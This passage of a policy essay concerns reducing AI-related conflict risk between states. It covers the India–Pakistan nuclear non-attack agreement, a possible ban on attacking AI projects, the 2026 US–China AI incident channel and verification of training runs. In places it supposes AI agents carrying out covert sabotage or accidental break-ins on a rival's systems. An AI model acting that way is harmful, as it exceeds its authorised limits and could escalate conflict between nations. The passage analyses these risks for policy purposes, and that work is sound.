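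States can also agree not to attack certain targets, which lowers the danger at the top without threatening anyone. India and Pakistan have done this with their nuclear installations. In the 1980s, Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto signed the agreement on 31 December 1988, and it took effect in January 1991.

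India and Pakistan have each promised not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action meant to damage the other's nuclear installations. The wording is broad enough to cover sabotage as well as bombing. Every 1 January since 1992, the two governments have exchanged lists giving the latitude and longitude of each installation. The exchanges went ahead in 2002, when their armies were massed along the border; in 2009, a few weeks after the Mumbai attack; and in 2026, less than eight months after the fighting of May 2025.

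There is no public evidence that India or Pakistan has deliberately attacked an installation on the other's list. During the 2025 conflict, rumours spread that India had hit Kirana Hills, where some analysts think Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. India denied the strike, and the IAEA said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had released radiation. India did strike the Nur Khan airbase, near Pakistan's nuclear planning headquarters, but the agreement protects reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material, not headquarters.

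The agreement has no inspections, and each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. It is also unclear how much the agreement has restrained either side. Bombing a reactor could spread radiation across the border and provoke a nuclear response, so both countries already had strong reasons to avoid it. The yearly exchange of lists is evidence that rivals can keep a narrow arrangement going through a crisis, but it is weaker evidence that the arrangement prevents attacks.

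A ban on attacking AI projects would face two extra problems. Attacking a data centre releases no radiation, so attackers have less to fear. MAIM also depends on being able to disable AI projects, so its supporters could not accept a ban that covered all of them, though they could accept one that covered data centres serving ordinary customers, which Hendrycks and colleagues already want to spare. Both sides could also promise not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, where Gartzke and Lindsay think secret attacks are most dangerous. Neither could easily check the other's compliance, but even imperfect compliance would remove some of the ways a small attack could lead to nuclear war.

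### The US–China channel

The United States and China have started with a less ambitious step, agreeing in September 2026 to create a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi had told their officials in May to set up a channel for talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two announcements used almost the same words, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

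US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

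Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not launch "major military actions" by itself. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Covert sabotage may not count as a major military action, so the pledge might not stop either country from letting AI agents carry it out. The rivalry also continued in the days around the summit, when the United States tightened its chip restrictions and Bessent alleged that Chinese models had played a part in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

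An incident channel could still be one of the safest measures, because a government could use it to admit an accidental break-in by an AI agent before its rival retaliated. In the first example, clearing up half of the false accusations would cut the yearly risk of nuclear war from 2.5% to 1.25% under the severe policy, but only from 0.25% to about 0.23% under the mild one. But a saboteur could also use the channel to claim that a deliberate attack was an accident. A rival would have more reason to believe a claim of accident if it came with records of the agent's actions, but a government might not want to share those.

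### What inspectors could confirm

Verification has a similar problem, because evidence that reassures a rival can also reveal secrets. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

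Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any AI training run above a certain size in advance. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Special hardware could confirm how much computing power a run used without revealing the training method. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without limiting that progress.

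Inspectors could check fairly well what happened at known data centres, but they would find it much harder to show that no others existed. Patell and Guest think this might require tracking a large share of a country's chips. Computing records would also not show progress that came from better algorithms, and they could help a saboteur by showing which sites mattered most and when a large run was due to begin.

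Daley thinks such a deal is most plausible when neither country expects a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival, and that is the situation MAIM is meant to prevent. The agreement would also do little to enforce a promise against sabotage, since the records might show that a training run had failed but not who was to blame.
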